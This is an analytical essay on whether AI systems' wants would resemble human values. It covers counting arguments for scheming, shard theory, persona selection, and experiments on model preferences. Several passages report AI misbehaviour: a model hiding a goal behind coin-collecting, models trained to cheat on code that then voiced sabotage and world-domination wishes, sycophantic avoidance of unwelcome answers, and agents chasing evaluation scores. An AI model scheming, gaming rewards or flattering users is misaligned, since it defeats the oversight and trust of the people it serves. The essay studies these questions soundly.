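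The same critic cited an experiment in which a game-playing AI was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. It learned to go right instead of learning to collect coins. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the AI learned to go for the coin. Astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted the new data, but training didn't find any of them. The defender answered that a small game-playing program can't scheme. An AI that understood its own situation could collect coins perfectly as a means to an unrelated goal, such as one involving aardvarks, and its training record couldn't rule that goal out. But the defender also granted that counting is negligible evidence unless there are other reasons to take that sort of scheming seriously.

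Carlsmith separates two versions of the argument. The strict version, described above, goes from "more schemers" to "expect a schemer". In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid it. He prefers the hazy version but admits it is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope think it fails for the same reason as the strict one, because there are also many ways to overfit.

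Carlsmith answered this objection with a story about Bob, who ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, we should take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food. Now we learn that last week, in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, Bob played golf. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but it is not clear that we should now be confident he didn't eat Chinese food. For that, we would need to know something about his taste in food. Carlsmith says that if researchers learn something comparable about AI training, he will happily give counting less weight.

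The story seems right to me as far as "take it seriously" goes, but it will not carry anyone to "almost certainly".

The hazy version supports a substantial, perhaps large, probability of alien wants. Yudkowsky's conclusion that hundreds of uncontrolled terms would all miss requires each term's chance of hitting to be so small that only something like the strict version could justify it.

Belrose and Pope also argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards generalising as humans want, since otherwise nobody would pay for it. Another critic attributed much of that success to people checking the results. When a network generalises badly, developers notice, work out what was missing from the data, and train it again, but nobody does this for an uncontrolled term.

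### Whether an AI has a separate place for goals

Years before today's language models, a commenter on LessWrong objected that talk of a random utility function assumes an AI has two separate components, one that is intelligent and one that holds the goals. The commenter said humans are not built like that, and gave the example of people who act against their own better judgement. Another commenter replied that evolution rarely produces neat designs, so humans are only weak evidence about what engineers could build. That reply was fair when people expected engineers to write the goals, but it is weaker now that gradient descent shapes the whole network at once.

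Belrose and Pope develop this objection by arguing that a network with its goal in a replaceable slot would have to carry knowledge useful for every goal the slot might hold. That is inefficient, and training does better when it shapes the whole network for the task. They think that an AI learns many heuristics, each triggered by certain contexts, and that "goal" is a label observers use to summarise the resulting behaviour. If so, it makes little sense to spread probability evenly over the goals a slot could hold.

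They argue that even if a system has an explicit internal objective, we might learn little from it about what the system pursues. For example, hospital software might ask a language model for many plans for an operation, score each plan for the risk of a malpractice suit, and pick the one with the lowest score. With an enormous number of plans to choose from, it would find plans that exploit quirks of the scoring program, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery. This is reassuring about blackmail, but a future full of things that happen to score well on a quirky internal test is close to what Yudkowsky predicts.

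Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, have developed a more positive account, called shard theory. It holds that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action in that situation, rather than installing a goal of getting reward. According to the theory, values grow out of many such learned influences ("shards"), each of which is active in situations like those that formed it. For example, an AI tutor that is rewarded whenever a pupil finally solves a problem might develop an influence that steers it towards getting pupils to understand things, and that becomes active when a pupil is confused.

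Carlsmith gives an example that fits this picture, though he uses it for another purpose. A man stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might well end up obsessed with bricks or preferring different charities, because whatever a mind practises under reinforcement can shape what it values.

If shard theory is roughly right, a given term could be much more likely to be good than a count of possible minds would imply, because the situations that form a language model's values are full of human requests, troubles and jokes. Different situations would also form different values, which gives the terms some of the independence that a hopeful calculation requires. But the theory doesn't specify which feature of a situation a value forms around. Whenever the tutor's pupil understood, the pupil probably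 also typed something like "I get it now", and an influence that steers towards those words would have earned the same reward. It is also not obvious how a value that formed around confused pupils would affect what an AI does with a galaxy.

Carlsmith doubts that one can explain goals away entirely. People book flights to New York because they want to be in New York and can see that the flight will get them there. An AI that plans in this way has goals in a fairly ordinary sense, wherever they are in the network. Humans evolved wants that differ from evolution's "target" without having a goal slot, so the pessimists' argument doesn't require an AI to have one either.

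### Learning from people and playing a part

In his 2023 interview with Yudkowsky, Dwarkesh Patel objected that a system trained on human text does not start with drives drawn evenly from all possible ones. He argued that the system has to simulate the thoughts and emotions that led people to write such text in order to produce it, and that this should give developers something like human psychology to work from.

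Yudkowsky asked whether an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer becomes Buffy. Patel preferred the analogy of a child whose parents tell it to be nice, and said the child is more likely to become nice than to put on an act for 20 years. Yudkowsky said that depends on what the parents ask of the child. His own parents tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and he learned to give the right answers but disliked most of it, while he absorbed the outlook of the science fiction on their shelves. Patel pointed out that most children do keep their parents' religion. Yudkowsky agreed, but said this is because the religions that last are the ones that suit human children, and that a religion brought by aliens would lose many more of them.

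Patel also suggested that training favours simpler systems, and that being nice is simpler than being something else that pretends to be nice. Yudkowsky replied that the system had to predict everyone on the internet, switching between them as soon as it identified the writer, and that nobody was training it to be any one person. When Patel wondered whether its motives might settle at the human average, Yudkowsky said that predicting every chess player in a database is very different from being an average chess player.

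The actor example shows that a human manner need not come with a matching human goal, but not how often the two differ. Actors are an odd choice for estimating this, since every actor who plays a character like Buffy is a person with human values. Yudkowsky's point about switching also fits the first stage of training better than the later stages, when developers reward a model for keeping to one helpful character. The later training may make the character's motives the AI's own, or it may only teach the predictor which character to play.

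A much older dispute depends on a similar distinction. The AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple machine to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what it learned as the basic values of a more intelligent machine. Yudkowsky predicted that the more intelligent machine would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that no superintelligence would mistake a molecule for a happy person. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because the AI could know exactly what Hibbard had meant and still have no reason to act on it.

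So the important question is which concepts an AI has while training is still shaping its wants. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the real problem as one of communication, because no set of training examples would fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good" to a young AI. Language models have turned out to handle such categories surprisingly well while developers can still change the models. This should raise anyone's estimate of how likely an AI's wants are to use human concepts. Defenders of the older view reply that human values shift so much on reflection that even a very clever person couldn't say exactly what "good" covers. They add that an AI may fully grasp the category only when it is too late to change what the AI wants.

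### Ice cream and friendly dogs

The pessimists' fullest answer is that selection itself produces the wrong wants. Human ancestors did better if they ate energy-rich food, and evolution gave them a liking for sweetness and fat, which were good signs of energy in the food available then. With those foods, liking the taste led to much the same choices as liking the energy would have, so selection did not distinguish between the two. Once people could make whatever they liked, they made ice cream, and later sweeteners with no calories. Each taste was a proxy that matched the real target under the old conditions and diverged from it when new options appeared. A superintelligence would have far more new options than people have had, so Yudkowsky expects its proxies to diverge much further from what its developers were aiming at.

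Patel didn't think humans had strayed so far, since most people still want children, have them, and care for their kin. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has yet offered them a better option. He thought many parents would agree to replace all their children's DNA with some other material that carries different information if it made the children healthier, brighter, and more cheerful, particularly if their friends were doing it. The thing evolution selected for would then be gone. Patel thought most people would refuse, though he would accept it himself. Yudkowsky added that anyone can already have a laboratory make large numbers of copies of their DNA, but nobody does.

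Patel wanted to go by what people do now instead of by imaginary offers. Yudkowsky joked that on that principle the calendar would never show 2024, since it never had before. This doesn't settle much, because we understand calendars far better than we understand preferences. A critic of Belrose and Pope gave a more useful reply to this kind of optimism by pointing out that fertility in South Korea has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. People there still love children, but they have very few now that they have new options.

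*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, complains that they support their thesis about alien preferences with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. An analogy is some evidence if the two processes are alike in the right way. Both find what works by repeated small changes and without foresight. But developers can look at the results as they go and change the data, as Patel said, which evolution never could. (Yudkowsky's reply was that nobody was yet being careful enough for this to help.)

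Taken at face value, the ice-cream analogy also counts against the assumption that all possible wants are equally likely. Ice cream is sweet and fatty because the food that shaped the human palate was sweet and fatty. If an AI's wants are proxies for pleasing people, they should be related to pleased people, even if the AI ends up wanting something like the tone of a grateful message. Like the puppets in Soares's parable, such a want is closer to human values than a random draw but may be no better for humans. The analogy therefore supports the view that an AI's wants will tend to miss the training target narrowly, and how narrowly depends on the training. Evolution's near misses also include love, friendship and music, which humans would hardly want to give up for a closer fit to evolution's target.

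Dogs are an encouraging precedent. People bred them from wolves by selecting the animals that got on with them, and most dogs seem to like people. Patel proposed a more ambitious version to Yudkowsky, in which people breed humans for both friendliness and intelligence. He said that after many generations this would produce people who were both very smart and very friendly.

Yudkowsky granted that something like this might be possible, but said it was not much like AI, because the breeders would start with minds very similar to their own, many of them already nice in the intended way. Even then, selecting for one trait brings along others, as happens in animal breeding, and people bred to be nicer than anyone has ever been would be outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle. When Patel later suggested removing power-seekers and letting the cooperative ones breed, Yudkowsky said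 that this works better when the animals are stupider than the breeder and stay in the environment where they were bred.

Dogs meet all those conditions. Their ancestors were already social mammals, they are less intelligent than their owners, and they live in their owners' homes. A superintelligence would fail the last two by definition or nearly so. Whether it meets the first depends on whether learning to write like humans gives a mind human-like beginnings, which the examples of the actor and the child were meant to settle.

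### Giving each theory its share

Someone who can't settle that question can weight the two answers, as in the earlier example of a person with a 10% doubt. Suppose a person gives 20% credence to the theory that an AI's goals inherit human concepts and 80% to the theory that they don't. Each of the AI's 200 terms has a 0.02 chance of being a good one under the first theory and a one-in-a-billion chance under the second, and the terms are independent within each theory.

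On the first theory, the chance that at least one term is good is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. On the second, it is about 0.00002%. Weighted by the credences, the total is

0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.0000002 ≈ 0.20

Almost all of this comes from the first theory. Whichever theory is true holds for all 200 terms at once, so it would be a mistake to average the two chances per term first. The average is 0.004, and 200 independent terms at 0.004 each would have a 55% chance of at least one hit.

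Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | Chance of at least one good term |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| 400 terms instead of 200 | 20.0% |
| Chance per term on the second theory is one in a million | 19.7% |
| Credence in the first theory is 5% | 4.9% |
| Credence in the first theory is 50% | 49% |
| Chance per term on the first theory is 0.002 | 6.6% |
| On the first theory, all terms are good or none are | 0.4% |

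The answer depends almost entirely on the credence in the first theory, provided that under that theory good terms are reasonably common and vary independently. Doubling the number of wants hardly changes the answer, and neither does making the pessimistic theory a thousand times less pessimistic.

Evidence about trained models can change that credence. Evidence four times as likely on the first theory as on the second should raise a person's credence in the first from 20% to 50%. The chance of at least one good term would then rise from about 20% to 49%. The AI would need hundreds of millions of wants to get the same rise from their number alone.

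## What experiments show about the values training produces

Nobody can yet read a list of wants out of a neural network, but researchers can make a language model choose between outcomes, watch what it does when it has no task, or retrain one of its habits and see what else changes. The results look very unlike a random draw from everything a mind could want. With a random draw, models from different companies would have little in common, and most of their wants would concern things that people have no words for. It is much less clear that the results show what the models want in the sense that would matter if one of them became a superintelligence.

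### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to find a language model's utility function. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times, and in both orders, because some models favour one letter whatever it stands for.

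They then gave every outcome a score that varies around an average μ with variance σ². In this scheme, the chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

where Φ is the running total of the normal bell curve. If x averages one point more than y, and each score has a variance of a half, the model should pick x 84% of the time. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the formula fits the answers as well as it can, and the researchers then test it on other answers.

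The formula fitted larger models better. Their choices were also less often circular, as when a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Tossing a coin for every pair would make a quarter of all triples circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%.

This rules out random answers but not random goals, since an AI with 200 alien wants could rank the 500 outcomes with perfect consistency. More capable models also had more similar scores. This bears more directly on the counting argument, because the scores would not converge like that if each model's goals were drawn independently from a vast range. Mazeika and colleagues suspect the scores converge because developers train the models on overlapping text.

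The researchers fitted a curve, U = a·ln N + b, to the model's scores for lives in each country, where U is the score and N is the number of lives. They used these curves to estimate how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about as many Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

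A model may trade lives at ten to one because it strongly favours some nationalities, or because it hardly responds to the number of people saved, so that even slight favouritism can outweigh a large difference in numbers. If two countries share the same a, their lives trade at e^(d/a), where d is the gap between their b's. When a is 1, it takes a gap of 2.3 to reach ten to one, but when a is 0.2, a gap of 0.46 is enough. Most people would not want an AI to choose in either way. But lives and wellbeing are human concerns, and the problem is how the model weights them. Yudkowsky predicts a different failure, in which the concerns themselves would be unrecognisable.

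The design could hardly have revealed a concern that humans wouldn't recognise, though, because people chose the topics and every item was an English sentence. A network with a strong preference for some pattern that has no name would still have had to choose between the kayak and the asteroid, so its answers could only have shown preferences among things humans talk about.

The same work includes two trends that matter for whether a good term would last. Larger models generally gave outcomes lower scores the more power those outcomes gave an AI by force. They also gave lower scores to futures in which their own strongest preferences had flipped. If the second trend reflects a real want, it would protect good terms and bad ones alike. But the scores were easy to change. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and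 its agreement with the assembly on questions it had not seen rose from 73% to 91%. Its political leanings also moved on a separate set of policies, but it is hard to tell whether the fine-tuning changed anything beyond its answers to such questions.

### What survives a change of wording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal value of lives was related to the forced choice. They retested GPT-4o on every pairing of 11 countries, using two scales. On the four-point scale, which required the model to lean towards one country or the other, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On the five-point scale, which had a neutral middle, it chose "no preference" every time.

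That may mean that the model is indifferent and falls back on a faint association with a country when it has to say something. It may also mean that "no preference" is the polite answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model might deny any favouritism if asked outright. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but under either one the ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to how the model would treat people.

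Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their method was sensitive to wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs, and the scores hardly changed. But every variant still forced the model to choose one of the options. Khan and colleagues found less stability when they gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between the people of two countries.

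Another check relies on the idea that someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A after A gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and made three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They set all seven versions against 30 fixed rivals. A model passes on a given rival if its rate of choosing the statement never falls as the statement improves. For three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the pass rates were:

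| Version of GPT-5.4 | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest version did worse than the middle one, with or without reasoning, so coherence in this sense doesn't always increase with scale. The test is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 48% fails the whole series. But if the seven rates came in random order, with no ties, only one series in 5,040 would pass. The models clearly respond to how good an outcome is, but too unevenly to infer from their choices the exact weights that an exchange rate requires.

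### Whether a preference changes what a model does

A term in a utility function is supposed to steer action. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences of this kind do. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the fitted scores predicted 94% of new choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures or translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the same model had ranked near the top in one version and near the bottom in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

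If a model cared about the outcomes, it should have written better entries for the ones it preferred. Over 8,400 comparisons, excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

The models could apparently write better than they had been. When the researchers added a plea to try hard, the resulting entry won 76.8% of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. The models also seem to have taken notice of imaginary sponsors. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor, even after the researchers had removed outright refusals.

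The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers were likely to have trained the models against. So a value that somebody had probably chosen did affect the work, whereas the preferences that nobody had chosen made no measurable difference to it. This is awkward for both sides of the dispute. If the odd exchange rates are not real wants, they are weak evidence that training produces alien terms. But the same goes for any pleasant preferences that turn up only in forced choices. (Words about harm may also trigger a trained reluctance without the model weighing up any outcome.)

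*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' preferences on standard tests from behavioural economics and their choices in strategic situations, where the result depends on what others do. The preferences did not consistently account for the choices.

### Tedium and free time

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from ten companies choices between tasks and made them start on whichever they picked. In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Some jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or inventing silly meanings for acronyms.

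Most models chose the short version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative, even when the amount of text was the same. This difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering.

This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to fun in Yudkowsky's sense, because the models show something like boredom with tasks such as alphabetising, which their developers would prefer they didn't mind. Wang and colleagues argue that training for helpfulness cannot easily explain it. They may be too quick to rule out the character that a model plays as the source. People generally dislike sorting lists, and helpful assistants in human writing are mostly people, so a network that imitates one could pick up the dislike. The researchers couldn't find out where it came from because they had no access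 to the networks before the later stages of training. They also didn't give the tasks to humans for comparison.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Their preferences were similar, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between any two models' rankings. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. Such a question scored 310 points lower on the chess rating scale, which means a model would choose it over an otherwise identical question about one time in seven. The researchers think this may be a leftover from training on human approval. An AI that once learned to please people by flattering them may now do so by avoiding bad news. If so, this is a small example of a model learning a proxy, because the training was meant to make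 the models helpful but also taught them to avoid giving unwelcome answers.

The researchers let models write whatever they liked, then worked backwards from the resulting texts to produce questions. Nearly every model liked these questions best, which the researchers call a preference for "leisure". However, a language model helped write these questions, while the rival ones came from Quora users. The models also liked well-written questions, so some of the preference for leisure may be a preference for good writing.

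The free writing was quite uniform. Each of the 20 models wrote 20 essays on subjects of its choice, and another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". The most common themes were memory and attention, and silence, stillness and the ordinary also came up often. The models differed more when they had a computer and web access instead. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

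A taste for reflecting on memory is human, or at least has a human subject. But hundreds of similar meditations from twenty similar models are too repetitive to fit Yudkowsky's idea of fun. A mind could dislike tedious chores and still fill its free time with repetition.

### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic had reported a more extreme case in May 2025, in the system card released with Claude Opus 4. When its researchers let two copies of the model talk freely, the conversations drifted towards consciousness and then into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. The copies exchanged Sanskrit terms and spiral emoji, and eventually nearly blank pages. This happened in several experiments, including some in which the copies began as adversaries. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish, the interviewer compares the end state to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism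 and suggests that a feedback loop produces it.

A feedback loop can amplify a small tendency. If each reply were only a tenth more rapturous than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as rapturous as the start. The drift may therefore reflect only a slight leaning towards bliss that nothing in the conversation counteracted, rather than a large weight on it. This is still somewhat relevant, because an AI that answered to no one would also have nothing to counteract its leanings. But describing a state as joyful doesn't show that the model steered towards it because of the joy, and few definitions of fun would include a page of silence.

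There is little evidence on newer models. *Model Welfare Assessment*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026), lists a reduction in spiritual behaviour compared with earlier models. The tendency may have been a quirk of a few models, or Anthropic may have trained it away. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its own welfare as if someone had trained it on how to answer them. When developers deliberately shape how a model behaves or what it says about its inner life, its behaviour and statements are weaker evidence of what training produces unintentionally.

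### Values that move together

The hopeful calculation depends on an AI's goals being fairly independent, but an effect called emergent misalignment suggests that they vary together. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that when they fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026), a third-party summary of later work, adds that the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for the insecure code.

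Anthropic saw something similar after training a Claude model to cheat on programming tasks. The model also showed impulses to sabotage and a desire for world domination, according to the notes in persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the spread as broad but uneven, since some test questions bring out much worse answers than others. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, looking for one that would let the network learn the task equally well but behave better in general, and found no convincing case. They could also partly predict which questions would get bad answers from the network's internal activity on those questions before the narrow training. This suggests that bad traits were already linked to one another, and that the narrow training acted on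 those links.

With 200 independent terms, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being good, the chance of at least one good term is 87%. If the terms come in ten bundles of 20, and each bundle is good or bad as a whole with the same 1 in 100 chance of being good, the chance falls to just under 10%.

But the bundles are also recognisably human. Hiding flaws in code has no technical connection to wanting to rule the world, yet a villain in a story may well do both. A network that groups these traits has learned the grouping from people. Bundling therefore lowers the value of having many terms, but gives some support to the theory under which each term has a fair chance. It also means that an AI with one good trait might get others with it, such as care, honesty and a sense of humour, which often occur together in likeable characters. The experiments above mostly show bundles of vices because researchers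 were looking for danger.

### The character or the network

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for many of these findings. A network first learns to simulate many kinds of characters, because it has to predict text by and about them. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, rewarding a model for writing insecure code that the user didn't ask for makes the Assistant more like the kind of character who would do that, including in its other traits. When the user has asked for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of bad character, so the Assistant's personality doesn't change.

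If this is right, nearly every experiment so far has measured the Assistant. Human data has pulled the Assistant's values a long way towards ours, much as Patel expected. Researchers can then study a version of Yudkowsky's question about the actor who plays Buffy, which is whether the network has any wants besides those of the character it is playing.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and found a direction in each model's internal activity that predicts which of two tasks it will choose. In Gemma, pushing the activity along that direction changed the choice. The researchers derived the direction from the model acting as the helpful Assistant, but it also predicted and steered the choices of other characters the model played, including an evil one whose preferences were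 opposite to the Assistant's.

The network seems to have some shared mechanism for preferring things, and much of what it prefers depends on the character it is playing. This is evidence against a simple version of the actor story, in which the character's preferences are only words and the real ones are elsewhere. Steering the model along the preference direction changed its choices, as we would expect if that direction drives them. But this is little comfort if the same mechanism works just as readily for an evil character.

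*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant character to another internal direction in the network and finds its position there somewhat fragile. Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can move a model away from the character. Training can fix a character more firmly. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes giving three open models 11 different personalities by training them on text that included the models' own reflections on their character. These personalities held up better than ones produced by a prompt or by pushing on the network's internal activity. However, surviving an AI's redesign of itself would take much more robustness than holding up in a conversation, and no experiment has come close to testing it.

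The two readings predict nearly the same results, so the results are only weak evidence for either. Suppose someone thinks the human-like tastes above were 90% likely if an AI's goals inherit human concepts, and 60% likely if only its character does. If they gave the first reading a 20% chance before, they should now give it about 27%. Stronger evidence would come from finding preferences that stay the same whatever character a model plays, and then checking whether those are human. Gilg and colleagues' results with an evil character suggest that many of the Assistant's tastes would change with the character.

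### When imitation does less of the work

The reassuring reading may not hold for later systems. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks today's language models are basically fine, mostly because they were trained on human text, but he doesn't expect this to last. His main reason is that he expects a new paradigm in which powerful AIs don't learn by imitating human data at all. Even if they still start from human text, he expects their behaviour to be shaped more and more by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. He also thinks competition will favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules, since an AI that has to get things done among adversaries can't give in too easily.

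The paradigm change is a forecast, and many researchers would dispute it. The growing share of reinforcement learning is easier to connect with the evidence. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer programming tasks to most other office work, and consider this unsurprising given how much reinforcement learning on code the models have had. In 2026, agents also pursued evaluation scores in ways nobody had asked for. One would expect wants like these to form around a scorer instead of around people. If an AI had a hundred of them, they would also be a non-random sample of possible goals, but they would cluster around passing tests, and humans would find much less to like in them.

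One reply to Byrnes is that much of human morality comes from culture rather than innate feeling, so an AI that has absorbed the culture may have absorbed the morality too. Claude already seems able to reason carefully about unfamiliar moral cases from intuitions it has somehow acquired. Byrnes agrees that language models absorb culture by learning to predict it, but he thinks people absorb it because innate drives make them want to, and that they especially copy the habits of people they admire. An AI that learned mainly from rewards and lacked these drives could know human culture thoroughly and have no reason to adopt any of it. If he is right, the convergence, the bundles and the dislike of tedium are evidence about AIs that began by imitating people, and the 27% in the example above should not be applied to an AI that didn't.

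## Whether fun and happiness would arise because they are useful

If Byrnes is right that powerful AIs will learn less and less by imitating people, human-like wants would have to arise in some other way, most obviously because they are useful. Curiosity helps people learn, boredom gets them to try something else, and pleasure teaches them what to repeat. Any capable mind has to do these things in some way, so perhaps almost any capable mind would end up curious, easily bored and able to enjoy itself. If so, the premise that nothing makes an AI's wants likely to resemble human ones would be false, even for an AI that had never read human writing.

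Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a mind has to do these jobs, but they deny that it needs human feelings to do them, or that it would keep those feelings once it had a more efficient method. Their argument is much more convincing for some feelings than for others.

### Curiosity and the value of information

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide human curiosity into the impulse to investigate, the pleasure of finding out, and people's approval of that pleasure. People approve of their own curiosity, and they also like to see it in a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container. A mind that only wants to get things done needs to investigate, but it doesn't need to enjoy finding out or to approve of that enjoyment.

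Such a mind can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out before it acts. Suppose that an AI that makes titanium cubes can dig in only one of two places. A known seam holds enough ore for 100 cubes. A patch of oddly coloured ground has a 1 in 10 chance of holding enough for 500, and otherwise holds nothing. If the AI has to choose blind, it should dig at the seam, because the patch is worth only 50 cubes on average. If it can survey the patch first, it will dig there when it finds ore and go back to the seam when it doesn't. It can then expect

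0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140 cubes

The survey is therefore worth 40 cubes, and the AI should carry it out if the resources the survey needs would otherwise make fewer than 40 cubes. If the patch had only a 1 in 100 chance of holding ore, the survey would be worth 4 cubes. The AI can work this out without feeling anything about the patch.

One might object that curiosity is most useful when nobody could have calculated the benefit beforehand, as when someone pokes at a discoloured patch of ground for no reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people don't really poke at things for no reason. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious and an odd patch of ground makes them slightly curious, but nobody wonders why their hand is still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution tuned curiosity to what used to be useful. A mind without the feeling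 could study past lucky finds, work out what they had in common, and set aside time for similar cases. It could also correct its policy much faster than evolution can correct human curiosity. For a long time people were satisfied with an angry god as an explanation of lightning, for example, and students still find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful.

This shows that a mind could manage without curiosity, but not that a curious mind would get rid of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it might, since a mind that relied on calculation instead would never be distracted by useless puzzles. But in a footnote they limit this to AIs that don't otherwise prefer to explore in an emotional way. That condition matters a great deal, because an AI that wanted to solve puzzles for their own sake would not regard the time as wasted. It would refuse to remove the taste for the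 same reason that the titanium-cube AI refuses to start wanting happiness. People would happily give up some of their urges, such as a craving for cigarettes, and would fight to keep others, and nobody knows which kind an AI's curiosity would be like.

An AI that stayed curious could also be curious about the wrong things. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what is worth exploring, which would probably differ from human ones. Even if it were curious about people, that might be no better for them than being ignored. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page of the supplement, they argue that if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, the outcome would likely be horrible.

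### Boredom and the endless cheesecake

Boredom keeps people from settling for something good when something better may be available. Decision theorists call the underlying problem the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and their usual example is a row of levers that give rewards.

Suppose that there are two levers. The old one always pays 6. The new one has a 1 in 10 chance of being a lever that always pays 10, and otherwise it always pays nothing. A single pull is enough to find out. A player with N pulls left can earn 6N by sticking to the old lever. If the player tries the new one, that pull earns 1 on average. Each later pull earns 6.4 on average, because the player keeps whichever lever turned out better. Trying the new lever is worthwhile if

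1 + 6.4(N − 1) > 6N

which is true when at least 14 pulls remain. A player with a long future should therefore explore, and a player with a short one should not. (In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate more repetition as they age because they have less time left to use anything they discover.)

If no lever in the example can pay more than 10, a player who tries new levers only to find the highest payout will stop exploring after finding one that pays 10. A bored human would still try others and accept a lower payout for the sake of a change, even with nothing left to learn, because they want novelty for its own sake.

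Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to consume tasty cheesecake and can only find out how tasty a cheesecake is by trying it. It spends its first million years using up one of its billion galaxies on every plausible kind of cheesecake, never trying exactly the same one twice. When further improvements have become infinitesimal, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that one kind until the end of time. It knows that a human would find this boring, but it isn't trying to entertain a human. It also loses nothing by no longer inventing things, because it explored every technology with the slightest chance of helping while it was using up the first galaxy.

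How much such an AI would explore depends on how quickly the improvements diminish. Using another galaxy for research reduces the amount of cheesecake it can make by about a billionth, so the research is worthwhile if it makes the remaining cheesecake better by more than that. Suppose that every tenfold increase in research added another 1% to the taste. The best plan would then devote about four million galaxies to new recipes. That is a lot of exploration, but the AI would still use 99.6% of its resources for repetition.

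One commenter on LessWrong thought pessimists overlook how much an AI's exploration would involve. Even a paperclip maximizer would have to solve hard mathematical problems, study its own history (which includes human history), design extraordinary machines and prepare for meeting aliens. The commenter predicted that its life could fill books far more interesting than anything people have written, and that it would quite possibly produce more of what humans value than all of history has. Yudkowsky replied that there might be nobody there to see any of this, and definitely nobody to be happy about it. If he is right, the maximizer would do many new things without any fun, because fun has to be experienced by someone.

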